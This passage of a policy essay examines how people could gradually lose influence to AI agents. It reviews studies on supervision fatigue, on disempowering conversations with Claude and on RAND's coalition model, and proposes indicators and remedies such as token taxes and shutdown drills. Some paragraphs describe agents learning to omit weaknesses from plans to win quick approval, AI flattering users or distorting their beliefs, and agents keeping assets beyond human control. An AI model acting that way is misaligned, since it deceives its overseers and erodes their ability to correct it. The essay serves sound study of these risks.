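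People who see a change coming cannot always stop it, though. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said that England's aristocrats could see what was happening and still mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Davidson answers that future leaders will have much better advice than the aristocrats had.

#### Leaders with honest advisers

Davidson tried to explain why leaders with truthful AI advisers might still fail to save themselves. He imagined a group of hundreds instead of a few dozen, and found several possible reasons why they would not act together.

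- They might not expect to die or become poor. If they would lose only their say over the distant future, they would have little selfish reason to make sacrifices now.
- They might adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as the view that AI deserves to inherit the world.
- They might hate their rivals too much to accept a deal that would help both sides, as often happens in long wars.
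- They might be unable to check that the other side is keeping its promises.

Suppose two countries agree to limit their military AI, and each wants to check the other's promise by having its own AI system inspect the other's. A proper inspection would cover all the training data and code, in case someone had hidden something. But neither country would admit a foreign system that might pass its secrets home unless it had already inspected that system, so each inspection would have to come before the other.

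One objection in the discussion was that political leaders today regularly choose bad advisers even though better ones are available. Davidson replied that AI advisers would be more likely to give adequate warning of death or total powerlessness than of a future that was much worse than it could have been.

Honest advice might also be hard to get. Davidson imagines AI companies that could build truthful systems but don't, because customers prefer flattery and the truth would make the companies look bad. He doubts this would go very far, because AI has to be truthful about anything customers can check and might then be truthful about other subjects too. Companies could also use truthful systems internally.

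He found the opposing case more convincing than he had expected. His question is still a serious problem for the claim that *everyone* would lose power, because the most powerful people would have the best advice and the most to lose. It offers much less reassurance to everyone else, because a president who learned from an honest adviser that citizens were losing influence might welcome the change.

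Ordinary people would then have to persuade each other, perhaps while AI systems produced most of what they read. One commenter on Davidson's post argued that even if groups favouring human control paid for only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing content, their material might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and people might prefer its message. This seems possible if people choose what they read, but less likely if a few companies choose for them.

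### What supervising AI does to the supervisor

News reports such as EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) have cited an MIT study of more than 20 companies alongside the gradual argument, though EconoTimes makes clear that the study's evidence is narrower. The study is Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, which summarises the work of an MIT group that received grants from Google and the Siegel Family Endowment. The researchers interviewed managers, technical leaders and workers in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing.

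Armstrong and Shah found that where companies used generative AI, workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff now watch a bot talk to customers instead of doing it themselves. They found no consistent evidence on whether the jobs needed more or less skill. They compare the new roles with older ones, from nuclear plant operators, whose work people tend to consider interesting and well paid, to factory machine minders, who often earn less.

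The study therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will increasingly supervise AI. It was about how AI could lead to better jobs, so it does not show whether workers gained or lost influence over their employers. But it stresses that employers have a lot of choice in how they use AI, and that employees can often influence how it affects their own work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents can make people worse at it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem as an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. An AI agent can make this worse by producing plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and by asking for approval so often that people stop paying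 attention.

Mitchell and colleagues review other people's studies linking sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and a loss of skill. In one study, experienced programmers supervising AI agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. Another study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. This evidence is early, and some of the other reports are users' accounts of their own experience. Shortcuts like the programmers' can also be sensible, since nobody has time to check everything.

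If developers treat approval as a sign of success, tired supervisors could also influence how future agents behave. Suppose a supervisor approves confident, easily skimmed plans within five seconds and sends back plans that list weaknesses. An agent trained on those decisions would learn to leave the weaknesses out, and the next supervisor would find it harder to spot a bad plan. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but do not report measuring it.

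One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. A reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow as they happen. Proposed remedies are for companies to ask supervisors to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, make them occasionally do the work without AI, or plant known errors to see whether they notice. These measures take time, and some evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A company under competitive pressure may therefore skip these measures unless the law requires them.

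A whole society could lose knowledge in a similar way. Acemoglu et al. (2026) model a community in which people's individual efforts to learn add to a shared stock of general knowledge. Good advice from AI agents helps each person but gives them less reason to learn. If people readily cut back their efforts and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone still gets good personal advice. MIT's summary of the work describes a "sweet spot" where modestly accurate AI brings a net benefit, while very accurate AI does more harm than good. The mathematical model shows that such a collapse is possible under certain assumptions, but it gives no evidence that one has begun.

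### What people notice in their own conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI and disempowerment so far. Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and Kulveit's research group used AI to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They define disempowerment differently from Kulveit and colleagues, calling a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince the person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting the economy first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their opinion.

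Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a conversation rarely reveals what somebody truly values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

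They also looked for signs of actual harm, and found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and acted on them. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

People seem to notice an action that turns out badly much more easily than a belief that AI has distorted. Users gave a higher share of positive ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret. If this pattern holds in politics, voters might resist an AI system that cut their pensions but not one that slowly changed their idea of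 a fair pension.

That comparison is speculative. The study also covers only one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses people who regretted something later and never told Claude. The AI classifier was within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot say why, though different kinds of people may have begun leaving ratings.

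The study's definition also leaves out most of what the gradual argument is about. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within their situation if they understand it and act on their own values. A citizen who is well informed and true to their values could therefore count as empowered while having no influence on the government. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the skill helps people understand the world, judge it or act on their values, so someone who has GPS but forgets how to navigate by the stars has not been disempowered. The study shows that AI can sometimes distort the judgment people would need to resist, but it does not measure their power to resist.

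### A way to measure who decides

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, come closer to measuring power itself in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their central idea is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive.

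The model represents how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In the model, people can lose their role if they drop out of the decision, if AI systems join it, or if AI systems control which options people see. The table applies these ideas to an invented council that votes by majority on where to build a hospital.

| Who decides | Size of a minimal decisive coalition | Can people decide without AI? | Can AI decide without people? |
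|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | Yes | No |
| Three people, after the council cuts two seats | 2 | Yes | No |
| Five people and four AI systems | 5 | Only if all five people agree | No |
| Four people and five AI systems | 5 | No | Only if all five systems agree |
| Five people, choosing from three sites that an AI system picked out of forty | 3 | Only among the three sites | It alone rules out the other 37 |

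When an AI system lists the options a council votes on, the votes look exactly as they did before AI arrived. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about the options they never saw. Anyone measuring AI's influence here would have to examine how the system made its list as well as how the council voted.

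The model defines its threshold by how power is arranged, not by a percentage of jobs or decisions. In the end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator, or a human council that always had to be unanimous, would also meet this condition, so it also matters who belongs to the coalition. Boudreaux thinks people might never recover from an end state controlled by AI, because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

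Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum level of human participation in areas such as elections, the military and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to check regularly whether they could still return decisions to people. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI handles. A fall in overrides could mean either that the AI has improved or that people have stopped checking it. The planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues propose could help show which.

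The model gives "losing control" a much more precise meaning, but it does not show how quickly real institutions are changing. RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would apply the model to new AI systems.

### Signs of resistance so far

Public concern about AI provides a basis for resistance. In October 2026 the polling organisation AP-NORC published a survey of Americans titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. But 21 per cent of adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. People can worry about AI in general and still rely on it for particular decisions, including political ones.

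New laws offer mixed evidence about whether people would resist. Four American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, but no agent lost anything as a result. The European Union's AI Act is more relevant because it requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems, interpret their output and override them. In July 2026, however, The National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, effective 2 December 2026. This suggests that governments may act faster against a harm with obvious victims than against a possible loss of control.

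AI companies now argue about the issue in public. In *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026), Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

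Newsweek reported that Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The dispute shows that people are noticing the issue, and that company leaders do not want the public to think they favour giving up human control. But all three companies sell AI that takes over decisions, and Anthropic's rivals had a commercial reason to criticise it. Amodei's distinction is reasonable for any single task, but the gradual argument is that people could lose their influence by handing over thousands of separate tasks, without ever deciding that AI should govern.

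### What would show that resistance works

Polls, protests and statements from executives show concern, but resistance works only if people keep a limit on AI in place even when doing so has disadvantages. Suppose one country requires human officials to decide every disability claim, while its neighbours save money by using agents. If the rule survived ten years and several changes of government, and the officials still caught errors that inspectors had planted in the agents' advice, that would be good evidence that resistance can work. If the officials approved everything in a few seconds, people would have lost their influence over the decisions even though the law was still in force.

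People taking back something they had already handed over would be even stronger evidence. For example, a city that had let agents run its buses for a decade might vote to return the job to human planners, who would be running a decent service within a year of the vote. If cities regularly voted for this but couldn't carry it out, people would have noticed the loss but resisted it too late.

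## A restrained version of the worry and how to test it

The worry about losing influence to AI agents does not need malicious machines, and nobody has to claim that the loss is inevitable or say when it will come. A restrained version holds only that people could lose their influence for good if four things happened:

1. AI agents become better or cheaper than people at most paid work.
2. Some agents keep and reinvest what they earn, or control assets that people own only in name.
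3. Firms and states come to depend less on people.
4. People lose the practical means to reverse this.

### What each step requires

Agents would have to take over so much paid work that the people still employed could no longer win much by striking. Customers might keep paying for human teachers and musicians, but this would protect people's bargaining power only if such jobs employed very many people.

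An agent can keep what it earns only if its owner gives up the profit, loses track of the agent or loses practical control over it. Strong competition between agents, or AI managers faithful to their owners, could prevent this. Most people could still lose their influence to the few who owned the agents, so whether agents keep their earnings affects who gains power more than whether ordinary people lose it.

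A state that still needed its citizens for one large task might have to go on serving them. A government that had automated its tax office but still relied on 200,000 human soldiers would have to keep those soldiers and their families reasonably content. Law, habit or conviction might also lead institutions to go on serving people they did not need.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a demanding test for the last step, because it counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. Meaningful influence requires that people can in practice choose important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates, but not that they approve every action an AI system takes.

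Dependence alone does not meet this test, since a country that relied on agents might still be able to train people to replace them. Even twenty years without recovery would not prove permanence, because the country might never have tried to recover. Anyone claiming permanence would have to explain what would keep blocking recovery, such as agents that owned the necessary equipment and refused to sell it.

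Each step in the argument needs its own evidence. If an agent ran a shop at a profit, that would help to show that agents can do paid work, but not that a country could no longer manage without them.

### How the probabilities combine

The chance that all four steps happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. The table shows the result for two imaginary readers.

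| Step, given the earlier ones | Calmer reader | More worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Agents become better at most paid work | 70% | 90% |
| Some agents keep earnings or control assets | 50% | 80% |
| Institutions depend less on people | 60% | 80% |
| People cannot reverse this | 30% | 60% |
| **All four** | **6.3%** | **34.6%** |

These numbers are invented to show how moderate disagreements multiply, and are not estimates. The two readers differ by at most a factor of two on each step, but their totals differ by a factor of more than five.

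The table's 30 per cent is the calmer reader's estimate of the chance that people would be unable to recover their influence if agents already held property and the state no longer needed its citizens. The same reader might put the chance at only 10 per cent on average across all possible futures, because recovery would be easier without those conditions. Using 10 per cent in the table would wrongly treat the steps as unrelated and cut the total from 6.3 to 2.1 per cent.

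The total also covers only one route. In a second, agents never keep anything and a few human owners control them all. If the calmer reader puts the chance that institutions then stop depending on most people at 40 per cent, and the chance that nobody can reverse this at 30 per cent, the second route adds 4.2 percentage points. This brings the chance that most people permanently lose their influence to 10.5 per cent.

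For a similar reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against multiplying every risk factor together. If one factor is zero, the product is zero, even when the harm could arrive in another way. The paper offers no probabilities of its own, but it divides the total risk of a permanent disaster into disasters that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that do not. Gradual disempowerment could happen without such a catastrophe, so anyone who counts only catastrophes in effect assigns it a probability of zero.

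80,000 Hours gives no figure either in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*. It reports disagreement over how serious the problem is and how it relates to other concerns about alignment, and it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. One difficulty is separating them from the risk of power-seeking AI and from the question of whether digital minds matter morally. The profile lists several reasons for thinking the problem is not pressing:

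- If people avoid the other dangers, advanced AI may help them solve this one.
- AI systems that are not scheming may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.
- There may be no good solutions.
- The outcome might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

80,000 Hours still considers the problem potentially very important and wants more people to study it. Its profile is a careers organisation's exploratory summary, not a survey of experts, so it is weak evidence about how likely the problem is and more useful for showing what people disagree about. Researchers could partly test whether AI would help people recover their influence, but no measurement could settle whether losing it would be bad.

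### Four indicators

The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and society. But figures on how much people use AI are a poor measure of influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes someone who gains little power when an AI hands them a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. Better indicators would track who can claim and redirect wealth, whom institutions need, and whether people could manage without AI agents.

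| Indicator | Data source | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Assets with no human residual claimant | Company registers, bank records, blockchain data | They grow faster than the economy for several years |
| Labour's share of income | National income accounts | A fast fall, concentrated in the industries that use agents most |
| Share of state revenue that comes from wages | Treasury and tax accounts | It falls while total revenue grows |
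| Ability to switch agents off and carry on | Unannounced shutdown drills | Institutions take longer to recover with each drill |

#### Assets that no person can claim

The value of assets with no human residual claimant should be close to zero today, so even slow growth would be informative. But ownership records can understate or overstate human control. A charity has no owner entitled to its surplus, yet human trustees decide how to spend it. Ines might own the lamp shop in name only. Researchers would have to find out who can redirect the money as well as who owns it. This is especially hard with crypto wallets, because the public ledger shows a wallet's payments but not whether a person or an agent holds the key.

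#### Labour's share of income

Labour's share has the best data but is easy to misread. The American figure was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different series, from the Commerce Department, which measures workers' pay and benefits against gross domestic income. The two figures are not comparable, so the gap between them is not evidence of a three-point drop in three months.

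US workers' share of national income also began falling long before AI agents could run a shop. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a fall from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001. In Roytburg (2026), *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, the economist Gregory Daco argues that the productivity gains behind the recent figures largely predate the AI boom. Roytburg attributes those gains to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Daco still thinks labour's share could keep falling, even below 50 per cent.

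Part of any future fall in labour's share of income could come from how statisticians measure it. Platypus Economics, a newsletter, points out that the usual measure of income includes money that businesses must spend on replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose businesses earn 100, pay workers 54 and spend 16 on replacements. Workers get 54 per cent of the gross income, but 64 per cent of the 84 left after replacements. If the businesses then buy chips that wear out quickly, they might still earn 100 but pay workers 52 and spend 20 on replacements. Labour's share of gross income has fallen to 52 per cent, but its share of the remaining 80 has risen to 65 per cent. Statisticians also have to decide how to divide business owners' income between labour and capital, since a baker who owns her shop earns money from both her work and her ovens.

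A sudden fall in the industries that had adopted agents, with no similar fall elsewhere, would be much better evidence that agents were replacing paid work than a low figure for the whole economy.

#### Where the state gets its money

The share of revenue that comes from wages is closer to a measure of whom the state needs. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most a state could raise by taxing labour, as a fraction of national output:

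(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5 per cent of output when capital receives 40 per cent of income to about 9 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, considers a fall on that scale highly unlikely. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) uses a simple model in which labour's share starts at 57 per cent. The share would have to drop to about 52 per cent in a single year for tax revenue to fall. Because the economy keeps growing, the share would have to drop to about 21 per cent by the tenth year to keep revenue below its starting level. ITIF expects displaced workers to find new jobs, as they did after earlier technological changes.

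This is reassuring about whether the government could pay its bills, but less so about whether it would still need workers. On the model's assumptions, the government would collect roughly as much money as before, but wages would provide only about a third of tax revenue by that tenth year, down from more than half.

Changes in tax law can distort this indicator. A government that cut income tax and raised sales tax would appear to need workers less, even though it still relied on their spending. The indicator also leaves out the state's need for soldiers, officials and votes.

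#### Whether institutions can manage without agents

An organisation may have the legal right to switch off its agents and physical access to the servers, but still be unable to switch them off because it has no other way to do the work. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, effective intervention depends on people being able to find the relevant systems, observe what they are doing and isolate them. Somebody must also have the authority to act, and essential services must have an independent fallback.

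A benefits ministry could test all of this by switching off its agents for a week without warning the staff. Inspectors would record how many claims the staff decided, how many they got wrong and how long the office took to return to normal. Such drills could provide evidence for the audits of human agency that RAND is developing.

A good result could still be misleading. Staff might hear about the drill and prepare, or cope for a week but not for a year. The backup system might use the same cloud provider as the agents, so both would fail in a real emergency. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* pointed out that human overseers may spot an error during a test and still do nothing, because they fear legal liability or their institution responds too slowly. Inspectors would therefore need to check that somebody stopped the faulty process.

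The indicators could count against the worry as well as for it. Suppose agents did most paid work for ten years, but people could still redirect nearly all assets and ministries kept passing unannounced drills. The claim that automation takes away people's influence would look much weaker. If people also kept winning policies that the owners of agents opposed, the claim would be hard to defend.

### Measures that could break the chain

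Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules requiring human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests while remaining competitive. They also want research into how to keep whole societies, not just single AI systems, in line with human values. More specific measures differ in which step they would stop and in their downsides.

#### Banning agents that support and copy themselves

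A government could ban agents that both pay their own running costs and copy themselves. Hosting companies would have to know which person or organisation was responsible for each agent, and cut off any agent without one. This would make it much harder for agents to accumulate wealth that no person could claim.

Most businesses would lose little from a ban, since owners want to collect their agents' profit themselves. It would mainly burden hosting companies, which would have to check their customers, and customers who want privacy. The main objection is that one permissive country, or one room of privately owned chips, could keep a banned agent running. But an agent confined to a few places would struggle to grow, so an imperfect ban could still be useful.

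Salib and Goldstein's case for peace through trade counts against banning agents that support themselves, though they too would restrict copying.

#### Keeping a human residual claimant

A milder rule would let agents manage businesses but require a person, or an organisation that people own, to take the profit and bear the loss, as in the proposed A-corp. Firms would have to register their agents and pay for mistakes they might not understand, so some would use agents less, which could slow the economy.

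The obvious objection is that a claimant may be one in name only. The law could therefore require that claimants be able to withdraw the money, change the agent's instructions and close the business, and inspectors could occasionally ask them to prove it. The rule would keep wealth in human hands, but it would not prevent very few people from owning it.

#### Token taxes

A token tax is a surcharge on the use of AI models. In Irwin and colleagues' example, under a 10 per cent tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens pays the government 10 cents. They propose collecting the tax where the customer is, so Argentina could tax its residents' use of a model that runs in an American data centre. Only AI companies above a certain revenue would pay.

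The tax would be hard to enforce because AI companies could under-report how many tokens they sold. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the count from outside. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on typical use of that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods do not yet work, so auditors would currently need the inside access that companies are most reluctant to give. A firm could also avoid the tax entirely by running a downloadable model on its own chips, unless governments kept track of the chips.

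Other objections are that the tax could drive AI companies abroad, discourage innovation and be expensive to run. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues answer that governments could delay the tax until AI profits were very large, exempt small firms and act together. ITIF objects more broadly to moving taxes from labour to capital, which it says would reduce investment and research and help competitors such as China. Irwin and colleagues reply that a tax on consumption avoids much of this harm because it does not discourage saving or investment.

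But that design would raise money without doing much to slow the replacement of workers. To protect investment, the proposal would tax only final consumption and exempt services that one business sells to another. The tokens that an agent uses to run Ines's shop would presumably be exempt, so the tax would give her little reason to keep a human bookkeeper.

Revenue from the tax could even make the state less dependent on its citizens, much as oil income can. Irwin and colleagues want the tax in place before governments lose their reason to look after people. Passing it early would help most if the law also committed the revenue to households in a way that later governments would find hard to undo.

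#### Wider ownership of capital

Governments could give people a stake in automated companies, for example through a public investment fund that paid everyone a dividend. Households would then have money to spend when wages fell, and firms would still have a reason to make what households wanted.

Buying a large stake would be expensive. If all the companies in a country were worth $50 trillion, buying a fifth of their shares would cost the fund $10 trillion, more than twice the yearly American tax revenue of $4.7 trillion in ITIF's model. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each of the country's 340 million people would receive about $1,200. The dividend would grow if automation made the companies more valuable, so buying early would matter a great deal.

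The main objection is that a dividend gives people very little influence, while whoever runs the fund would have enormous power over the economy. Giving people voting shares would spread that power, but many would probably sell their shares when they needed money.

#### Rehearsed shutdown

Regular practice at working without agents would protect people's ability to take back what they had handed over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that, well before any crisis, people maintain human expertise, independent infrastructure and workable alternatives, and keep decisions open to challenge.

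Suppose an office decides a million claims a year. Agents cost $2 a claim and people cost $40. Giving people 5 per cent of the claims, so that they keep their skills, would nearly double the yearly cost of using agents alone, from $2 million to $3.9 million. An all-human office would cost $40 million, more than ten times as much.

A private firm might not be able to afford this if its rivals relied entirely on agents, so the law would have to require it of all of them. Public offices face less competition and could start sooner. Drills might also become a formality, or each institution might pass only because it could borrow staff and computers from the others. Holding some drills on the same day in a city's banks, hospitals and ministries would show whether they all relied on the same backup.
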